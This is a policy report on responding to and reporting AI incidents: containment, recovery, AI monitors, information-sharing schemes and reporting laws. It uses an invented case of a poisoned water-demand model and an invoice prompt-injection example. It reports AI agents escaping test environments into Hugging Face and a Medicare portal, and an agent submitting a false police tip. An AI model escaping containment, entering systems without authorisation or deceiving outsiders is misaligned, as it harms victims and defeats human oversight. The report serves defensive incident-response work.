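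| Model | The model gives bad answers whatever it reads | Every service that uses the model needs a substitute |

Removing an agent's tool permissions is usually the best first step in containing an incident. The agent can then no longer act on anything outside itself, while the model and its memory stay intact for investigators. If that isn't enough, CoSAI suggests blocking or slowing incoming requests, switching off high-risk features, adding stricter filters, requiring a person to approve actions, or returning to an earlier model.

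Saul warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent partway through a task can corrupt the systems that use its work, and isolating the store of documents that a model consults can take down the whole service. Saul therefore wants a decision tree for each part of an AI system, showing the possible actions, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Engineers and managers should test the trees together, to combine the engineers' knowledge of what a service depends on with the managers' knowledge of what it is worth.

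Staff should take over from an AI system when the service has to continue and checking the system's output would take at least as long as doing the work themselves. This works only if there are enough staff who still know how to do the work. Two trained dispatchers can run a city's pumps, but a bank that screens two million payments a day would need more than 4,000 people if each payment took a minute. The bank's fallback might instead be simple automatic rules, with people checking only the largest payments.

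### Recovering (practice 7)

After an ordinary cyberattack, engineers restore the system from a clean copy made before the intruder arrived. This works for an AI system only if the earlier version of the model did not have the fault.

Reverting to an older model makes sense after data poisoning if the team has a version trained before the tampering. The team needs the date of the tampering rather than the date of the records, because an attacker can alter last year's records today. After a prompt injection, an older model will probably be just as vulnerable, so the team should deal with the material that carried the instructions and with the agent's permissions. After a control incident, an older model may behave better, but the gap in containment that let the agent out will remain. Practice 7 is therefore to verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work.

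Passing a few hundred tests gives little assurance that a repaired test environment is secure. If 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. A developer that runs 10,000 agents a day could still see up to 100 escapes a day if each agent tried once. The developer needs either far more tests or a physical barrier whose strength does not depend on how the agent behaves, such as a network with no connection to the internet.

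Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to learn about the relevant risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is sensible, since engineers whose training run is late have a strong incentive to say the repair is finished. Executives feel commercial pressure too, but a named executive who approved a restart will find it harder to blame the engineers later.

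### Duties of providers, users and victims

In November, NIST said it still has to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, the organisations that deploy models, and their users. Until it does, the most workable way to divide them is by what each party controls.

| | Model's provider | Organisation using the model | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | Keep old versions and their histories; staff an emergency contact | List machine accounts; log prompts and actions; keep a manual fallback | Include other companies' AI agents in its response plan |
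| During it | Stop the affected copies; preserve records of the model | Cut permissions; keep the service running; preserve its own logs | Lock out the intruder; save evidence; ask the provider for the agent's records |
| Afterwards | Find and fix faults in the model; tell other customers | Test the repaired model on its own data; decide whether to restart | Rebuild affected systems; change exposed passwords; inform its customers |

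The utility, not the provider, must decide whether to run its pumps by hand, but it cannot see whether the same fault has appeared at other customers. Their contract should therefore set how quickly they share records with each other. It should also set how much notice the provider must give before withdrawing a model, since a sudden withdrawal could cause an outage at a customer with no fallback.

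The victim is in the weakest position because it has no contract with the developer and may not know whose agent it has found. A readiness check from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes a scenario in which a supplier's internal test breaches a customer's systems. It covers whether the customer's plan sets out whom to call, what to request and what the customer owes its own clients. Another question is whether victims that use AI to investigate could switch to computing capacity they control if their model provider refused to process the evidence. An organisation should find out before an incident, since stolen files and attack tools resemble material that a cautious provider blocks.

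### A poisoned forecast, hour by hour

This invented case applies these steps to the water utility. The utility uses a supplier's forecasting model across its ten equal-sized districts and retrains it every month on its own meter readings. This month's version went live on Tuesday.

- Thursday, 06:50: The tank in a hilltop district runs dry for the third morning in a row. Repair crews have found no leak.
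- 07:20: An operator compares the forecasts with the flow meters at the pumps. Nine districts show an error of about 3%. In the hilltop district, the new version has forecast a quarter too little water every morning. The fault changed the city's total by only 2.5%, so it set off no alarm.
- 07:40: The duty manager declares an incident and takes command. The operator runs the hilltop pumps by hand and leaves the other nine districts alone.
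- 08:00: An engineer copies the model, its training data, its recent forecasts and the log of changes to the meter database. The engineer also cancels that night's automatic deletion of old files.
- 10:00: Two dispatchers arrive and begin to schedule all the pumps from last year's demand tables. Only then does the engineer cut the model's link to the pumps.
- 11:30: The security team finds that someone used a contractor's account nine days earlier to lower the hilltop readings in the database. The team disables the account and starts to trace what else it touched.
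- 13:00: The supplier confirms that its original model is unaltered and that no other customer has the same error. The poison came in through the utility's own data.
- 15:00: The team picks last month's version, which predates the tampering, and tests it against a month of flow-meter records. Its error is 4% in every district.
- Friday, 05:00 to 09:00: The dispatchers keep every tank supplied. The old version makes forecasts alongside them but controls nothing.
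- 10:00: The operations director sees that those forecasts were accurate and lets the old version control the pumps again. A dispatcher must now approve any forecast that differs sharply from last year's figure.

The utility ran its pumps by hand for 24 hours. Suppose this costs £1,000 an hour in overtime and extra electricity, or £24,000 a day, and that a morning without water in the hilltop district costs £150,000 in tankers, bottled water and compensation. If running the pumps by hand would prevent the loss of water, doing so for a day is worth the money when the chance that the model is at fault exceeds 16% (£24,000 ÷ £150,000).

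On Tuesday, after one empty tank, that chance might have been 1%, since nearly all empty tanks have ordinary causes. The expected loss from leaving the model on would then have been £1,500. A utility that saw 25 empty tanks a year and switched to manual control each time would spend £600,000, mostly on false alarms, and its staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

By 07:20 on Thursday the chance was perhaps 80%. Waiting until Monday for proof would have put the district at risk for four more mornings, with an expected loss of £480,000. Four days of manual control would have cost £96,000. The threshold for acting also depends on who lives in the district. If a dialysis clinic there raised the cost of a dry morning to £1 million, the utility should act once the chance reached 2.4%.

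The engineer could also have shut down too early by cutting the link at 07:40, before any dispatcher was ready. The pumps might then have stopped in all ten districts, which at £150,000 each would have cost £1.5 million, ten times the damage the poisoning did in one morning. The utility's most expensive mistake was on Tuesday, when nobody made the comparison with the flow meters after the first empty tank. The comparison took half an hour, and making it then could have avoided two dry mornings and saved £300,000.

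### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI left a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped tests and entered real organisations' systems. Johnson reports that many of the AI companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer; shutdown procedures cannot help with any that went unnoticed.

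OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to Johnson, critics object that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a small group of little-known non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. They ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms.

The criticism is fair for part of the work. A response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network, preserve evidence and confirm that nothing is left behind, which is what a victim most urgently needs. It may know much less about why an AI agent took those steps or whether the next version would do the same, and METR specialises in studying such behaviour. A serious breach by an AI agent needs both kinds of investigator, and the victim should have a say in who examines its network.

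OpenAI has since paused work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

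The company also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This improves containment, but its value depends almost entirely on how quickly a person or an automated system raises the alarm. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions after the order, but if nobody noticed the problem for six hours, it would already have taken 10,800. Halting the agent also does not secure passwords it has exposed or undo changes it has made in someone else's network.

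### The industry and Japanese guides

CoSAI approved its framework for practitioners in October 2025, the year before those breaches. The framework divides incidents into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias problems, and misuse. Its sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory. Each playbook should explain how to recognise the incident, judge its severity, contain it, repair the system and communicate with those affected.

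The framework maps its advice to NIST's 2025 functions, but its own response plan closely follows the 2012 cycle that NIST abandoned. The older sequence is easier to follow under pressure, although a team that followed it literally might wait until the end to draw lessons.

CoSAI also provides a sample table of who does what in an incident. When a model has to be taken offline, the incident commander is responsible for the decision, an AI engineer carries it out, lawyers advise and the communications staff are notified. With such a table, the water utility would have avoided an argument. But the table omits the model's supplier and the person who runs the pumps, who best knows the consequences of a shutdown. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table, and they should add these two roles first.

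The framework also does not deal clearly with control incidents. The nearest entry in its main list is unexpected or harmful output, meaning nonsensical, unsafe or policy-violating material that a model generates. An agent entering another company's network is a rather different kind of incident. The October 2026 practices deal with control incidents much better, but are weaker on biased decisions and faulty forecasts.

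Japan's AI Safety Institute takes a more general approach. In its guide, the institute sets out a conceptual framework for limiting damage from AI incidents and keeping businesses running, and treats response as part of making AI a "controllable business asset". According to the institute's summary, the guide is not a list of best practices. It is for chief AI officers, security chiefs and other senior managers, specialist response teams, and policymakers.

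A conceptual framework would be of little use to a dispatcher facing an empty tank. It might be more useful to the utility's directors, because its emphasis on continuity prompts them to consider how customers will get water while the model is off. The Japanese guide is also intended for organisations that operate AI, whereas the American practices are mainly for developers. A utility could reasonably use the Japanese guide when asking its board for money, then use CoSAI's playbooks to decide how to spend it.

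### Voluntary practices and AI monitors

None of these guides is binding. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did expect developers to accept reports from victims and coordinate with them. But a victim such as a hospital can use a reporting channel only if the developer has opened one and the hospital can work out whose agent it has found, and it cannot force either to happen.

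One argument for voluntary guidance is that agencies can easily revise it. Another is that the basic measures already work. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), experts argue that established cybersecurity and policy measures can largely control the risks of language models.

That claim also undermines the case for relying on companies to act voluntarily. If the measures were already well established, rich companies could have used them before the summer of 2026. Yet according to Johnson, cybersecurity experts found that the companies' test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. Johnson reported in October that Senators Cantwell and Rounds want the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory. Even a short list of legal duties should include a tested shutdown procedure.

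The arguments for and against AI monitors are more evenly balanced. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, which may share the same blind spots. According to METR's Chris Painter, the companies that do so cite the volume of data they have to sift.

The companies are right that the volume of actions makes it impractical for people to review each one. Suppose a developer's agents take 600,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each can check 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the developer would need more than 200 reviewers a day. Most of them would spend their shifts looking at harmless file operations. If an AI monitor flags 0.5% of the actions, or 3,000 a day, one reviewer can check nearly all of the flagged actions.

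In addition to the people reviewing what the monitor flags, two more reviewers could check a random 1% of everything it passes. If the monitor was missing ten harmful actions a day, they would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one on any given day and a 95% chance within a month. That is far too slow to stop an incident, so the limits on access and network connections have to work independently of the monitor. But it is quick enough to discover that the monitor has a blind spot, at the cost of two salaries.

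## Reporting incidents and sharing information

When a developer discovers that one of its AI agents has been inside a hospital's network, it has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. The hospital needs to know within hours which accounts the agent used so it can lock them. A regulator needs to know what went wrong and whether it could happen elsewhere. Other developers need to know about the weakness that let the agent out, but they don't need the hospital's name.

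### Reports, notices and exchanges

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of large AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing at NIST's May 2026 workshop. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has happened. The notification is one-way, usually from a company to a regulator, and must be made within a set time. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at learning and prevention.

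The Forum treats affected parties as participants in incident response, so its scheme has no separate category for notifying victims. It should have one, because a company can report an incident fully to a regulator and still leave a victim, such as a hospital, unaware that its passwords are in someone else's logs.

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie each reporting requirement to a public purpose. This helps settle arguments about deadlines. A report meant to help a victim lock out an intruder comes too late after a month, however thorough it is, but a month's delay does little harm when the purpose is to count incidents and spot trends, and the extra accuracy is worth having.

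### Sharing information under CISA's playbook

The main federal channel for sharing information about attacks on AI dates from 14 January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which is entirely voluntary, explains how companies can share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry and other governments.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process suppliers' invoices. An attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent changes a supplier's bank details. The bank can email the JCDC or fill in CISA's web form. CISA supplies a checklist, which the bank might complete like this:

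| Checklist heading | What the bank might submit |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed attack that the bank saw for itself |
| First detection | The time, the sender's address and a hash of the invoice file |
| System and network flaws | Whether the weakness is already public and in use by attackers |
| Affected AI system | The model's name, version and developer, and the tools the agent could use |
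| Victims | One bank and one supplier, with moderate financial harm |
| Wider effects | No sign that the attacker reached other systems |
| Mitigations | A clerk now approves every change of bank details |
| Attacker | Unknown, with a list of the techniques used |
| Technical data | The hidden instructions and what the agent did in response |

The last row is probably the most useful to other companies, because they can search their own invoices for the same wording. CISA accepts incomplete submissions, which matters on the first day, when the bank may be able to fill in only two or three rows. It prefers companies to report unpublished attack methods through its separate, more secure vulnerability reporting page.

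CISA's analysts check the submission, combine it with information from other sources, anonymise it and add context. They might then warn other companies, notify victims who don't yet know they have been attacked, publish an advisory, share a way to detect the attack, or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers. They can do several of these at once and change course as they learn more.

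The sender sets how widely the information may be shared using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that security staff use around the world.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients if they need it |
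| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A restrictive label protects the bank but makes its report less useful to others. If the bank marks everything TLP:RED, CISA's analysts need its permission before they can warn a hospital that uses the same agent. The bank would do better to mark its name and losses RED and the hidden instructions GREEN. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a recipient who ignores one mainly risks losing the sender's trust.

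If the bank meets the conditions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, sharing does not waive its legal privilege, journalists cannot obtain the material through freedom of information requests, and regulators cannot use it in enforcement. The Act also protects the bank from liability for sharing through the Department of Homeland Security's official process.

These protections cover only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The hidden instructions would very likely qualify as an indicator, and a filter that blocks them would very likely qualify as a defensive measure. An internal memo on why nobody had reviewed the agent's permissions for a year probably would not be covered, although other banks might learn more from it. The Act is also an unreliable basis for sharing, because it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and is due to expire in December.

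CISA's playbook excludes risks to life, health, property and the environment, as well as fairness and ethics, so it does not cover the hospital chatbot that recommends a wrong dose. It is also poorly suited to control incidents. A developer could share the network flaw that its agent exploited, but it is much less certain that the Act would protect an account of why the developer's own monitoring failed.

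### What an AI-ISAC would add

The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would share warnings about AI across all critical infrastructure sectors. In an existing ISAC, a member that suffers an attack tells the centre's analysts, who typically remove its name, compare the attack with others and send an alert to the other members. A member with few security staff, such as a small hospital, can then block an attack that a larger member has already investigated.

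| | CISA's playbook | Frontier Model Forum | Planned AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | CISA's partners, though anyone may submit | Large AI developers | Critical infrastructure operators across sectors |
| What they share | Attacks on AI systems, and flaws in them | Flaws, threats and dangerous model abilities | Threats to AI security |
| Who runs it | CISA | The industry | Homeland Security, with NIST's AI centre and the national cyber director's office |

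The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) shares information among companies that develop AI models, rather than the banks and hospitals that use them. Its members tell one another about jailbreaks, data poisoning and attempts to break into their models. They also share information about what the FMF calls "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A rival developer can use this information to test its own model for the same ability, but a hospital could not act on it.

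In the months after the invoice attack, the Forum might help several developers harden their models. CISA might publish an advisory if the bank's label allowed it. The AI-ISAC's advantage would be that its members use AI and expect to act on an alert the same day.

The designers of an information-sharing group for AI incidents will have to decide whether AI developers can join. If developers are excluded, members could still tell one another about attacks, but nobody present could repair the model. However, a hospital might hesitate to criticise a supplier's product in front of the supplier. A sensible compromise would be to let developers receive technical details and send fixes, while letting operators such as hospitals meet without them.

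The designers should also include control incidents, even though the word "threat" suggests an attacker. If a test agent enters one water utility through a common brand of remote-access software, every other utility that uses the software needs to know, whether or not a criminal was involved. NIST has listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

### The last three October practices

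The October 2026 practices end with a reporting stage. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 to notify government and practice 10 to share information publicly. The agencies say that whether some practices apply may depend on the incident's severity.

The developer and the hospital have to share information with each other, because investigators need both the developer's record of every command its agent sent and the hospital's record of what those commands changed. They can also use the channel for outside reports that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend under practice 2. A useful first notice from the developer would give the times, the systems and accounts involved, whether the agent has stopped, and the phone number of an engineer who will answer. The developer would send it without waiting for an explanation of why the agent did it.

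Notifying government lets officials connect incidents that victims see as unrelated. It also helps when the developer finds a network address in its logs and cannot tell whose it is, or when the victim is abroad. A national cyber agency usually knows its foreign counterparts and can reach them at night.

Public disclosure lets unidentified victims check their own records and lets customers judge how the developer behaved. But a detailed account could help attackers before victims have fixed the vulnerability. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the dates and signs of intrusion first, and the technical explanation after the fix.

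SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* describes newer official advice on how to talk to customers. CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of four allied countries released the nine-page guide for service providers on 2 September 2026. The agencies treat crisis communication as a central part of incident response, as important as technical repair.

A developer may still be unsure which events to report. The October guidance covers control incidents even if they affect nobody outside the company, but in its press release the NSA (2026) describes them as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A developer that relied on the press release instead of the guidance, which is the better authority, could fail to report an agent that disabled its monitor on a sealed test network.

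### Binding duties and their deadlines

Binding duties exist, but governments wrote most of them for other kinds of event. The table shows the main ones at the start of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model's provider | Serious incidents | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
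| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System's provider | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 under a May 2026 agreement |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | National response team and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
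| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Infrastructure operator | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Not yet binding |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
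| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models defines "without undue delay". A signatory should send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, and then update the AI Office as the investigation proceeds. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must comply with the Act but not with the code's deadlines.

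High-risk systems under the AI Act include those that help choose job applicants or control water supplies. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for most of them until December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028. The reporting duty applies only to systems that are legally high-risk, so the delay effectively postpones it too.

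The Cyber Resilience Act has the most practical reporting timetable. A manufacturer must send a short warning within 24 hours, add what it has learned by 72 hours and follow with a final report. It must also tell affected users. But the Act concerns the security of the manufacturer's product, so an agent that works as built and enters someone else's network may not trigger the duty to report.

The US federal rule on incident reporting has been delayed. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but CISA missed the statutory deadline and then lost more time to a shutdown of its parent department (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA has since sent the final text to the White House budget office (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino,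 *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

CISA's voluntary incident form now collects more detail on intruders' techniques, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. The new version also cuts duplicate questions and helps analysts decide which reports to read first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). For incidents involving AI agents, the most helpful detail for linking two reports would be the name of the model or its developer, when the victim can identify it.

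California and New York have laws that regulate developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. As enacted, California's law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following: theft of or tampering with a model, if this leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

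New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and moved its start date to 1 January 2027. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the main federal AI bills now before Congress would leave stronger state rules in place.

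US companies also have older reporting duties. According to Mondaq, public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and firms supervised by New York's financial regulator must notify it within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. A listed New York bank that found an AI agent in its systems might have to file both reports, and a third with CISA once CIRCIA takes effect. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says utilities can likewise have to report one incident to several federal agencies, "each with its own clock and definition".

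The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the new CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The simplest test of success will be whether an operator can send one form to everyone it must report to. If an operator must file four forms and each takes three hours, its staff spend 12 hours on paperwork in the first few days, while they are also trying to contain the incident.

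China sets much shorter deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious cyber incident within an hour. As with CIRCIA, the victim does the reporting. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) recommends that China also require frontier developers to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks and maintain safety policies. It places these requirements in the prevention and monitoring phases of the country's emergency framework.

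### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

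Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told Australia's signals intelligence and cyber agency on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

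| Stage | Approximate length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | 58 days | Better monitoring; no reporting deadline had started |
| Discovery to notice | 26 days | A duty to notify victims promptly, which none of the laws in the previous table clearly imposed |
| Notice to first contact with OpenAI | 12 days | An emergency contact and a faster handover in Canberra |

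Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The complaint is fair, but OpenAI did not know about the incident for more than two-thirds of the 84 days before it sent its email. Every deadline discussed so far starts when someone discovers, determines or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. A company with poor monitoring can therefore comply with a 24-hour rule and still tell the victim two months after the incident.

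The 26-day delay after discovery is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Based on the known facts, California's law would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign of catastrophic risk. New York's law had not yet taken effect. CIRCIA requires the victim to report, but the victim did not yet know about the incident, and the law covers only American infrastructure.

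The EU's code comes closest. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day deadline would have required a report by around 20 August, three weeks before the email. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and lawyers could argue that the AI Act does not cover a research model still under test.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system that would have worked better, with one addition. Before releasing an AI system, a developer would have to give the government a "national security case", a set of claims about why the AI system is safe. Any event that weakened one of these claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. An agent's escape would weaken a claim that the developer can contain its agents, even if the escape harmed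 nobody. The agency could also coordinate emergency containment and demand information for an investigation.

Under the proposal, a government office would have received a notice by about 16 August. This would have helped Australia only if that government then had to share the notice with Australia. The proposal would also need to cover models in testing, because a duty that starts at public release would come too late for a research model.

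Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government too. No duty on OpenAI would have prevented the last 12 days of delay. Any agency that runs public websites should have an address for urgent security reports that someone watches day and night, and should require whoever opens a report to call the national cyber agency at once. Developers would also need to look for that address before writing to a general inbox.

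### The false police tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to find and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The harm was small, but the same action could have done serious harm. If the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it, the police might have spent days investigating an innocent person, with no reason to think that a machine had written the tip.

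None of the laws in the table clearly applied. Nobody was injured, and no computer lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The agent did not break into anything, because anyone may submit a tip. Even a law that required developers to notify people whose systems their agents enter would not have applied. A better rule would require developers to notify anyone whom their agents have contacted, deceived or harmed without being instructed to, except for trivial contact such as loading a public web page.

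The tip fits the agencies' October definition of a control incident much better, because that definition includes unauthorised communications with outsiders. Under practice 8, Anthropic would contact the police. But the agencies published that practice three months after the tip, and because it is voluntary, it would not have set a deadline.

A 24-hour reporting duty would have removed whatever part of the two months came after discovery. To shorten the rest, a developer could hold every form a test agent tries to submit to a real website until a person or a separate system approves it. Agents could still read public pages quickly, and the few attempts to send something would stand out. Agents could also identify themselves and give a contact address in their web requests, so that website owners knew whom to contact. That would help with honest mistakes, though an agent trying to avoid notice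 might leave the address out.

Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which deals with the cause more directly than any reporting rule.

### Why companies hold back

A company that discloses an incident may face lawsuits, lose customers and give attackers useful information. Suppose a developer expects disclosure to cost it $20 million in legal costs and lost business. If it conceals the incident, it expects a 10% chance that the incident will come out anyway, at a cost of $100 million. The expected cost of concealment is then $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money would conceal the incident.

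California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. If silence had a 10% chance of being exposed, and the fine applied only then, it would add at most $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, too little to make reporting cheaper. The chance of exposure matters far more financially than the fine. At 20% the developer would break even, and above that reporting would be cheaper. Outside auditors raise that chance, as does whistleblower protection, which California's law includes. A legal deadline may also help, because a compliance officer can point to it when a sales director wants to wait.

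Safe harbours reduce the cost of disclosure. One that removed all $12 million of legal costs would make disclosure cheaper than silence, but it would deny the hospital compensation for real damage. A narrower safe harbour would stop regulators and claimants from using the report itself as evidence, but they could still build a case from the hospital's own logs. If that cut the legal costs to $9 million, disclosure would cost $17 million, still more than silence at a 10% chance of exposure. The narrower version is fairer to victims, but it needs auditors or whistleblowers to make exposure more likely.

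CIRCIA gives operators who report incidents narrow legal protection. Regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained only from a report under the Act, and nobody can sue an operator for having submitted one. Regulators and plaintiffs can still pursue the operator for any negligence that led to the incident.

Anonymity suits near-misses best because there is no victim who needs to know whom to contact. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the people who committed them report them within ten days, except when they involve accidents or crimes.

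The method would work less well for frontier AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a detailed account of a test could easily identify the company involved. To reduce this risk, a central body could delay reports of near-misses and publish them in batches, with dates and technical details made less specific. Members would get slightly less information, slightly later, which is acceptable when no harm has yet occurred.

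Fear of helping attackers is a poor reason to delay telling the victim of an incident, because the victim is already exposed and attackers learn nothing from a private call to the victim's security officer. It is a good reason to delay publication. Developers can withhold the technical method from the public until people have had time to make repairs, as software companies do with vulnerabilities.

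The FMF objects to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also warns against designing information exchanges that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If an engineer describes odd behaviour to peers at another company, a regulator might later say that the developer "discovered" the incident that day and missed its deadline. Lawyers would soon tell engineers not to share such observations. A reporting law could prevent this by stating that a tentative discussion among peers does not start the reporting period. It should also state that the period starts once the developer has good reason to think an outside organisation's system is involved. Otherwise, rival companies might know about a breach for weeks before the hospital does.

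The objection about analysis is weaker when reports come in stages. Australia lost 26 days while OpenAI waited for a complete account, though a few lines would have let officials check the portal in that time. A first notice can mark every uncertain fact as uncertain and still be useful. The law could require that notice within 24 hours, a fuller account at 72 hours, and a final report on the cause once investigators have found it. Companies would also need protection for early statements that were honest but turn out to be wrong, because a developer that risks punishment for an early error will delay its report.

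## Using AI to find and repair software flaws

Incident reports help other organisations only after someone has exploited a weakness. AI models can now find thousands of weaknesses in software, so defenders have a chance to repair many of them before attackers exploit them. But finding a flaw does not protect a water utility until the utility is running a corrected version of the software, and most of the work comes between discovery and installation.

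### From a scan to an installed patch

Suppose a utility's pump controllers use an open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse) to handle network messages. A flaw in the library lets a stranger crash a controller. Removing the flaw takes seven steps.

| Step | What has to happen | How much AI speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone scans the library's code and notices the mistake | Enormously |
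| Confirm | Someone reproduces the crash and checks whether the flaw is already known | A good deal, though people still review many reports |
| Rank | Someone judges how urgent the flaw is | Partly, because AI may not know where the library is in use |
| Write the fix | The library's maintainer changes the code | A good deal |
| Test | The maintainer and the controller's manufacturer check that the change works and breaks nothing else | Partly |
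| Distribute | The manufacturer builds the new library into an update for the controller | Little |
| Install | The utility takes each controller out of service and updates it | Little |

If these steps take 30, 5, 1, 14, 7, 14 and 60 days, the utility is protected after 131 days. If AI cuts finding the flaw and writing the fix to one day each, the total falls to 89 days, which is only about a third less even though finding the flaw is 30 times faster.

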